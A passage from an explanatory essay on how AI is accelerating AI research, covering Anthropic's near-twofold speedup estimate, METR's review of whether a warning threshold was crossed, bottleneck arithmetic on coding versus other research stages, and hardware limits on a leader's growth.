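The secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to know when a lead has started to grow. In August 2026 Anthropic said in a public document that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just under a twofold speedup, and that Anthropic considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR used the private figures to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 on one of Anthropic's main indicators.

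Anthropic has set twofold acceleration due to AI as a warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic said in its stock market filing only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra thinks the company already has. In Sytsma's simulations, rivals did best when they acted before the gap was large, which is difficult if they learn about the acceleration months later.

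### One slow part after another

The cable sped up the news but not the ships, so an even faster cable could have done little more for a cotton merchant. Sytsma, by contrast, assumes that advanced AI can replace people in every kind of work, so no human task slows the rest.

Present-day AI is somewhere in between. Anthropic's engineers ship eight times as much code as before, but its models are improving only about twice as fast. The two figures would be consistent if coding had taken up 57 per cent of the time needed to improve a model. Doing that part eight times faster and the other 43 per cent at the old speed cuts the total time in half. Even if coding took no time, the work would go only 2.3 times as fast. This is a simplification, since extra code is not always useful and some of the speed-up had other causes.

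The slow parts seem to include some of the most important ones. *AI加速自身发展，研究称Anthropic模型改进速度近乎翻倍* (2026), 凤凰网's Chinese version of a Reuters account of METR's assessment, reports that AI cannot yet make very important contributions to the most critical stages of training without human help. Anthropic's staff had informally estimated that AI made them about twelve times as productive, but METR warned that such figures were unreliable. Still, METR saw no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year, and if AI learns to choose experiments and judge their results, the remaining 43 per cent will shrink as well.

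Hardware may then become the bottleneck, because running experiments takes chips, no matter how quickly researchers can design the experiments. In Sytsma's strong-feedback example, a hardware limit cut the lead's growth from 70 per cent a year to 15 per cent. The leader can spend its extra income on more chips, but its rivals can buy more too, unless export controls or a shortage stop them.
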